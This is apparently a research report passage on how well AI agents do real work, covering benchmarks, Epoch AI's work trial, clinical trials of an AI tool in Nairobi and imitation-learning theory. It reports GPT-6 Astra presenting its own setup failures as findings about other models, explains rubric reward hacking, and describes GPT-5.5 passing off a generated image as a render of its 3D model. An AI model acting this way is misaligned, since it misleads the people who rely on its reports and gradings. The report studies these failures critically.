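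When the APEX-Agents benchmark launched, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, at 24.0 percent. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model passed more than 13.4 percent of them on all eight. *APEX-Agents* concludes that the models had the ability but used it inconsistently. RL is good at reducing this kind of inconsistency.

### Paid freelance projects

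*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. Clients had already paid an average of $633 for each project, and the freelancers sold copies of their work to the researchers for an average of $41. In one project, an agent receives a recorded voiceover and must make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

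The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Some agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, or drawings of a house that changed shape between views. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

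| Test | Average time for a professional | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 hours | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash | 82.4%, Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | 2.5%, Manus | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

Task and project lengths vary widely around the averages in the table. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median for GDPval's public tasks at 2.34 hours, and the median freelance project took 11.5 hours.

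Better set-ups account for part of these gains. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first Remote Labor Index runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents behind the mid-2026 results had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized each piece of work until it approved it or the money ran out. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) similarly warns that Mercor's public ranking runs each model at maximum reasoning effort with the latest version of the test software, so scores from other set-ups are not directly comparable.

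Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents and about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so the gap may not come only from the difference between doing tasks and doing whole jobs. Evaluators have to judge the index's freelance projects by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of video, animation and 3D design, where models are weaker than they are with text.

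The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, so length alone does not explain the gap either. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### A trial with employees' tasks

Epoch AI's work trial is closer to an ordinary office job. Six models each attempted 11 tasks based on the organization's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

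The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced work that met on average 65 percent of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limits too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

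Both mistakes look like a failure to question the set-up when the results were odd, rather than a gap in textbook knowledge. A model that can plan an experiment has presumably learned that a token limit can cut off an answer. Researchers often learn to question their own set-up by having experiments go wrong. A lab might be able to teach this with simulated experiments that contain hidden faults, but an expert would first have to think of including them.

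In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These results come from a handful of tasks at one research organization, and the choice of tasks makes the models look worse in the October result. Epoch AI has partly automated simple chart-making in its own work, and it removed that task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch AI removes each task that a model masters, the models will keep failing the trial even as they take over more of the work. The models have still made progress since February 2026, when Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI and it failed all of them.

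GDPval's 74 percent and Epoch AI's result conflict less than they seem to. GDPval's judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as one professional's, which might also need revision. Epoch AI decides whether it could use the work without changes. The GDPval result also came from fully described tasks, while the models Epoch AI tested had to find much of the context themselves.

### What bounded tasks leave out

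Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval gives a model the full context of each task, whereas at work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. Models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of tacit knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can learn these things only in use, so a high GDPval score is not evidence against their argument.

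In all three tests in the table, the model receives one prompt and returns one result. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually go back and forth with a client or manager to find out what is wanted, then revise the work after feedback. In most jobs, they also have to take account of a company's policies and strategy. APEX-Agents imitates some of this with irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but the model can't ask anyone questions.

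Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out a lot of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded team projects and projects that require contact with a client, such as tutoring. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization, and learning from outcomes matters most in this kind of work.

Newer tests cover longer stretches of work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which a model must handle changing responsibilities over a simulated nine-hour day and follow the organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models scored below 20 percent. The best models can therefore handle some changing demands, at least in simulation.

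Brand and Burnham expect models that score high on bounded tests to be useful for separate tasks, but not to replace a worker. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. On this view, expert data could be very valuable to a lab even if models never learned the rest of the job.

### Whether a rubric measures quality

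A rubric can fail because graders apply it inconsistently or because its criteria leave out part of what makes the work good. Mercor has good evidence that inconsistency isn't much of a problem for APEX-Agents. Experts marked 747 model results against individual criteria, and the grader model agreed with them 98.5 percent of the time. A grader that always answered "not met" would have agreed 71.6 percent of the time. Agreement is easier because the criteria cover narrow points, such as whether an answer gives the right price-to-earnings ratio.

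Agreement is much lower when graders judge a whole piece of work. On GDPval, two human experts agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. The grader came close to the human rate, but that rate is itself low, and OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for people.

The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement among its human evaluators, 94.4 percent. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the work was unacceptable. If two evaluators each accepted a share $p$ of the projects at random, they would agree with probability

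$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of the work at random would agree 95 percent of the time, about as often as the actual evaluators did. At an acceptance rate of 41.3 percent, chance agreement falls to 52 percent. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the agents' work became more complex. Measuring agreement again at today's success rates would show much more about whether people can reliably recognize acceptable work.

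The more serious problem is that the criteria can leave out important aspects of quality. Mazeika and colleagues tried using a detailed rubric for each project but abandoned it because they found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They had people judge each project as a whole instead. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks from Artificial Analysis (2026), keeps a rubric but combines its score with separate comparisons of analysis and presentation.

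Epoch AI's trial shows that a partial score can be misleading. At the launch of APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 percent of the criteria and fully completed 24.0 percent of the tasks. In Epoch AI's trial, the leading models met 65 percent of the criteria but produced nothing that Epoch AI would have accepted unrevised. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, they can propose promising research directions but struggle to design an experiment that would test them.

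Mercor's paper says that the share of criteria met can be more useful for training than the pass rate, because it rewards partial progress. But a model trained on that share can raise its reward for a long time by improving the parts of its work that matter least.

### Work that fools the grader

Besides missing criteria, a rubric can be open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. For example, a rubric for medical answers might give a point for each diagnosis mentioned. A model could then learn to list as many diagnoses as possible, which would raise its score but make its answers less useful to a patient. A physician could add a penalty for unlikely diagnoses, but would have to foresee the problem or notice it during training.

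The Remote Labor Index documents a case of work that looked better than it was. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the problem, but a grader that looked only at the picture would have missed it.

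The same team built an automated judge that was supposed to open the files as a client would. They adjusted it to match human evaluators on earlier models, then used it to evaluate two newer ones.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, the automated judge's acceptance rate rose by about 16 points, while the human rate rose by 5. The automated score therefore overstated the improvement about threefold, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the agents it grades, since both struggle to operate professional software.

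This is good evidence that a grader can become less accurate as models improve, but it isn't evidence that models had learned to exploit a rubric. The judge assessed whole projects, and nothing indicates that labs had trained models against it. To test for exploitation directly, researchers could train a model on a set of rubrics and have experts compare its answers blind at regular intervals. If the rubric score kept rising after the experts stopped seeing improvement, the model would be learning to satisfy the rubric rather than to do better work.

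### Why higher scores do not show what bought data did

The best score on APEX-Agents more than tripled within a year, while labs were buying large amounts of similar material. At least four changes other than these purchases could also have raised the score.

One problem is that test tasks can leak into training data. Mercor published all 480 of its tasks with their rubrics and reference answers, so a lab could train on them by accident or on purpose. The Remote Labor Index is better protected because its developers keep 230 of its 240 projects private. But a lab could easily buy other freelancers' old projects, and training on those might raise its score without any leak. Hong and colleagues compare such training to preparing a high-school student for the SAT, the American college entrance test.

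Pretraining also improved in 2026, and a better base model would probably have scored higher even with the same post-training. Labs expanded general RL that year, and testers gave models more time and better tools.

A better prompt can sometimes improve a model's work without further training. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and to look at images of its finished files. The share of attempts in which it inspected its files rose from 15 to 97 percent. Stray black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its success rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points. The model's weights had not changed, so some of its failures came from not using an ability it already had. This slightly supports the strong form of pretraining sufficiency, although most of the gap to perfect work remained and GPT-5 had already had post-training.

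Labs keep their training sets secret, so outsiders cannot separate these causes. Even full disclosure might not show how much of the gain came from each, because they work together. Suppose a better base model alone would raise a score from 24 to 40 percent, expert data alone would raise it to 45, and both together would raise it to 82. The separate gains are 16 and 21 points, and the remaining 21 points depend on having both. This is plausible because a better base model produces more successes for RL to reinforce.

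Testing a model on tasks that no lab has seen can show how much of a high score comes from preparing for a particular test. If a model that scored 82 percent on APEX-Agents scored 60 percent on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, preparation for the published tasks would be a likely reason. Epoch AI's tasks are useful partly because they come from its own work. But a similar score on the new tasks could be due to purchased data, better pretraining or both.

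The companies that make tests often have an interest in the results. Mercor sells training data to the labs it ranks, OpenAI ranks its own models on GDPval, and the data vendor Scale AI helped create the Remote Labor Index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialized data suppliers to write 206 tasks for the benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Such companies know how to write realistic tasks, but their involvement makes the tests more likely to resemble training material. The quality of the tests also varies. In one batch of eight reviews, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed and had too little information to assess the other four.

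### How much of the economy the tests cover

Mercor's map of AI benchmarks shows that most occupations have no good test of this kind. Mercor matched the prompts in 29 benchmarks to the tasks in the O*NET database and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts corresponded to it. Only 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or 5 percent, were covered, and 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

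The tests concentrate on well-paid computer work. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. In law, they cover many of a lawyer's tasks but hardly any of a legal secretary's or a court clerk's, even though AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree.

Mercor's figures are provisional and probably too low. Mercor left out tests that models had already mastered and those that only ask for answers or advice, and it limited how many it included from each field. Language models matched the prompts to the tasks and estimated the working time. Some of the uncovered hours go to physical work, which these computer-based tests could not measure. The companion dataset to *Joules-to-GDP* covers a little more work, with 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval left out,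 such as purchasing managers and environmental scientists.

Kan and colleagues think tests of the best models shouldn't aim for broad coverage. They expect AI to matter most in a few fields, such as chip design, finance and software, because many other tasks aren't worth the price of a frontier model. Testing only those fields is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of AI. But it cannot show whether skills learned there carry over to a court clerk's work, so it is of little help in deciding whether each occupation needs its own expert data.

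## Field trials in clinics and other workplaces

A benchmark evaluates only the model's answer, but in a clinic or an office that answer helps only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. Field trials can measure whether people do this and whether it helps, and the best ones are in medicine. They are also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has to learn by doing.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

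Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics, although the two groups it compared add up to 39,579. The team came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

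AI Consult checks the record of a visit as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice the officer may open, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. The officer still makes every decision. The tool used GPT-4o, which Penda did not fine-tune but gave a prompt with a summary of clinical guidelines, a description of its clinics and examples of when to use each colour. This setup is close to the fairer version of strong pretraining sufficiency, in which a general model gets the manuals a new employee would receive. However, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4o may have included medical material.

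Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. From 1 March to 18 April 2025, officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35 percent of visits without the tool and 29 percent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 percent without it and 49 percent with it.

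The physicians judged the care from notes, without seeing the patients, and two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there had been an error. Officers with the tool also wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. But they also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which longer notes are less likely to explain. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

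When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest that the effect may be larger because AI Consult is also a language model that assesses notes, so officers were already writing for a similar model.

### What Penda changed during use

An earlier version, from February 2024, gave good advice but had little effect. Penda reviewed 100 of its responses, rated 85 of them at least 4 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But officers had to click a button to ask for advice. They used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

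Much of the work on the next version concerned timing. Penda first intended to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the officer finished a section of the record. In another early design, closing one red alert could set off a new check of a half-written note and produce another red alert.

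Other problems appeared only after the launch on 30 January 2025. Officers complained that the model recommended tests their clinics didn't offer, so Penda revised the prompt. Staff watching officers at work found that responses slowed when many people used the system at once, so the advice came too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

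After a month, officers with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers who couldn't see them. Penda knew this because the model ran silently during the other group's visits. Penda then appointed enthusiastic officers to help their colleagues and told each officer how they ranked on unresolved alerts.

| Type of error | Reduction, 30 January to 28 February | Reduction, 1 March to 18 April |
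|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (-5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (-3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. For diagnosis and treatment, the tool might have had no effect in the first month. The later reductions were two to three times as large, but the intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the intervals gives p-values of 0.07 for the change in treatment and 0.18 for the change in diagnosis, so chance could explain either change.

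The red alerts are more convincing evidence. At the start, both groups of officers left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. An officer can sometimes clear an alert by rewording a note, so part of this drop may not reflect better care. The faster software, the better prompt, the coaching and the officers' own practice all came within a few weeks, so nobody can say which helped most.

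Penda did not retrain GPT-4o during the study. It used what it learned to change the prompt, the software and the habits of its staff, and most of those lessons were about the clinic rather than medicine. The model already had enough knowledge to be useful, which supports the idea that general training can supply much of the knowledge a field requires. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that an organization has to discover some things by doing the work, though here that took weeks rather than decades. The officers also learned, and the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, with no such fall in the other group.

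Experts could have supplied some of this in advance. For example, someone who knew a Nairobi clinic could have written a rubric that penalized requests for a test the clinic doesn't have. But a rubric for the model's answers would not have shown that the answers arrived too late.

### Whether patients did better

Eight days after a visit, Penda phones patients to ask how they are. About 39 percent answered. Among those who answered, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

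Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Of those who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9 percent looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate ones, probably because the first group had got the medicine they wanted. A system that counted it as a success when patients didn't go to another clinic could learn to overprescribe, so feedback from the field also needs expert interpretation.

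*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger test of patient outcomes at Penda, which started four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent).

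The raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw officers without the tool and 90 saw officers with it; at another, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with an interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but there may have been a small one.

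The tool improved the officers' recorded decisions. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts approved of the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) refers to this result. A rubric would probably have shown the same improvement, since experts would write it to reward appropriate diagnoses and plans. But patients' health barely changed, at least within 14 days.

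One reason is that officers often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases and partly followed it in 57.3 percent. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72 percent of the time. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

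The trial also had little room to show a benefit, because few treatments failed in either group and Penda's standards were already high. Officers in both groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. Some in the comparison group may have used AI Consult during the first study and kept the habits they formed. GPT-4o is now an old model, though a newer one would still help only if officers took its advice.

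### When members of the public ask

GPT-4o did worse when people without medical training used it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people in the UK acted out written scenarios, such as a student suddenly developing a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

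| Stage | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66 to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and in nine of those the participant never supplied more. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions, only a third of them relevant, and participants were not good at picking the right one. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room.

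The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for people with a model. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Simulated patients did not reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues had a language model play each participant and consult the same three models. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did. They were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. Perfect prediction would give a slope of 1, meaning that a scenario ten points easier for the simulated users was also ten points easier for people. The measured slopes for naming conditions were between -0.17 and -0.01, all indistinguishable from zero. The slopes for choosing what to do were a little better, at 0.20 to 0.33.

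This should concern vendors that plan to fill training environments with simulated customers and colleagues. A model could become very good at helping a simulated patient who reports every symptom clearly, but gain little skill with a real one who forgets to mention a stiff neck. Developers could make simulated patients more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real conversations, but then they would need data from real use.

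The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act as patients. Someone really in pain might describe it better, or might panic. The data are from August to October 2024, and current models may ask better questions. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well today's chatbots serve patients. It is much better evidence that a high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee useful advice, because the same models produced both results.

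The results may differ from Penda's partly because of who supplied the information. Clinical officers know which symptoms matter, and AI Consult read their notes automatically. But professional training doesn't always solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

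Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) covers a study in Science that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the study, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians at diagnosing complex cases.

An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test. It turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into encounters where a physician or an AI system chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case supplies the answers. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of these cases, compared with 22 percent for physicians working from memory and 36 percent for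 physicians using textbooks and web searches. On emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

The comparison favoured the AI in one respect. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, but the study tested generalists working alone, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Microsoft's panel added further gains, averaging 11 percentage points in the 2025 version. This suggests that general progress in AI was enough to produce large gains in diagnosis, though purchased medical data may have contributed to that progress, and some of the published cases may have been in the pretraining text.

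A simulation has the advantages that every case has a known answer, the AI and the physicians face identical patients, and ordering the wrong test hurts nobody. Microsoft's simulation also required more than an exam question does, because the AI had to find out the facts for itself. An AI that asks for facts could overcome one failure that Bean and colleagues saw, in which patients never volunteered the important symptom.

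Microsoft's simulated patient answers from a complete case file and never misunderstands the question. The study also ends at the diagnosis, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the research did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

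Some studies fall between simulation and field trial because they test a model on the records of real patients who have already been treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel that, among other tests, gave an OpenAI reasoning model past emergency cases. In one case, the model correctly suspected that lupus, an autoimmune disease, was causing a patient's symptoms. Overall, it matched and often outperformed doctors. Real records are messier than cases prepared for a journal, but a clinician had already decided what to examine and write down, and no one treated a patient on the model's advice.

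### Outside medicine

For law and banking, much of the evidence comes from tests such as APEX-Agents, in which nobody acts on the answer. Epoch AI's trial with its employees' tasks came closer to real use, since its staff judged whether they could use the work. But their judgements, like the physicians' ratings at Penda, assess quality and don't show what would have happened if someone had relied on the work.

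Penda's design would carry over most easily to customer service. A company could give a model to a random half of its staff and count how many customers came back with the same complaint within two weeks. This count would miss some mistakes, much like Penda's problem with inappropriate medicines, because a customer who receives a refund by mistake doesn't complain. Someone who knew the company's rules would have to check a sample of the decisions.

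In law and banking, the outcome of a piece of work may not be known for years. A badly drafted clause does no harm until the parties have a dispute, and a borrower may make payments for a long time before defaulting. By the time a trial produced results, the lab would have replaced the model several times. Expert judgement is then the only practical source of quick feedback, though experts may miss what matters in the end.

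### Ruling out rare harm

Neither Penda study identified a patient whom the model's advice had harmed. That does not make the risk zero. If harm occurs at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. To rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without harm.

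The AI group in the first Penda study made 20,589 visits, so the upper bound on the rate of harm is about one patient in 6,900. Penda handles 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could harm up to 58 people annually at that rate. The later trial had 4,693 patients, which gives a looser bound of one in 1,600.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that staff noticed every harm. The first study collected only 12 patient safety reports in ten weeks. If half of all harms went unreported, the bound would double. The visits were also not fully independent, since 57 officers handled all of them and each officer's habits affect many visits. If visits to the same officer had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard correction would reduce the 20,589 visits to the equivalent of about 4,500 independent visits.

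A trial needs even more patients to show whether AI changes the rate of a harm that also happens without it. If a serious complication normally affects one patient in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial.

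### Whether purchased cases can find unknown failures

A lab could afford to buy 30,000 cases, which would cost $6 million to $60 million at $200 to $2,000 each. It would need far fewer to test for a danger that experts already suspect. Suppose one visit in 1,000 involves a particular emergency, and the model mishandles 10 percent of these. In a clinic, the mistake would happen about once in 10,000 visits. A physician who suspected the problem could test the model on 30 versions of the emergency and have a 96 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

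That doesn't work when nobody knows which failure to write down. The bound of $3/n$ applies only to cases like those in the sample, and a sample that experts invent, like a rubric, covers only situations they have thought of. If they leave a situation out, even 30,000 perfect answers don't show how the model handles it.

Buying a random sample of real records or running a model silently during real visits, as Penda did, would solve part of this problem, because each situation would appear as often as it does in practice. Physicians would have to read the model's advice in full instead of applying a fixed rubric. This could catch bad advice that no one had predicted, at no risk to patients. Reviewing 30,000 cases at ten minutes each and $170 an hour would cost about $850,000.

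A rubric for a model's advice would not catch failures that come after good advice. During the first month at Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The model had issued several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but red alerts did not reliably appear on officers' screens at that time, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. The advice would probably have scored high on a rubric, and only use in a clinic could show that the warning might not reach anyone. Once a trial has exposed such a failure, engineers and experts can build it into a simulation and test for it thousands of times.

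## Learning from use after release

Penda Health improved its tool without changing GPT-4o's weights. A developer can also change a model's weights by training it on what happened when people used it. How errors build up over a long task partly determines whether this training teaches the model anything it couldn't learn from purchased examples and simulations.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a model has learned a 20-step task, such as valuing a company, by imitating experts. In the situations the experts faced, it acts differently from them 1 percent of the time. After one wrong step, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered. For example, if the experts never mistyped a growth rate, their demonstrations don't show how to notice that mistake. In the worst case, the model then gets every remaining step wrong.

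If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $T$ the number of steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most $T\epsilon$, and leaving it can spoil at most $T$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

$$T\times T\epsilon=T^2\epsilon$$

which is 4 in this example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and cite a case in which errors really do grow this fast. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and can stay wrong after a mistake until a second mistake reverses it. With the same numbers, their formula for this case gives 1.9 expected mistakes.

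Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model attempts the task, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. The expected cost then falls to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to this cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake at once, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 0.2.

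| Steps | Imitation only | Correction, a mistake costs 1 step | Correction, a mistake costs 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 |

The table assumes a 1 percent error rate throughout, which slightly favors correction. That rate is harder to achieve with correction because it applies to the messy situations the model gets itself into, rather than the tidier ones in the experts' data. Correction also loses its advantage when nobody can undo a mistake, such as a payment that a banker can't recall, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

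This argument doesn't require a real workplace. A lab could pay bankers to open a model's half-finished spreadsheets and take the next step, and the physicians who review ChatGPT's responses already do something similar. The theory is a reason to buy corrections of the model's own attempts as well as perfect examples. The lab would have to keep buying corrections, though, because each new version of the model makes different mistakes.

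Imitation may also work better than the first bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many demonstrations a model needs instead of taking its error rate as given. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to fine-tune language models. Their proof limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the task, rather than summing separate limits for each step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model uses the same weights at every step, the model's expected shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Without further assumptions, interactive correction can't improve on that. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

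The proof assumes that the model could in principle reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. This assumption fails if a physician reacts to how pale a patient looks but the model sees only the notes. Experts are also inconsistent, and their inconsistency can bring back the quadratic growth unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues think that interactive correction probably does help in practice, but that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

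### Errors in the simulator

RL in a simulator removes the problem of unfamiliar situations, because the model practises in whatever situations it reaches. But the simulator may not respond as the world would, and its errors compound too. The simulation lemma, as given in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that a simulator's errors about what happens next can distort its estimate of a model's performance by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length, while errors in scoring distort it less.

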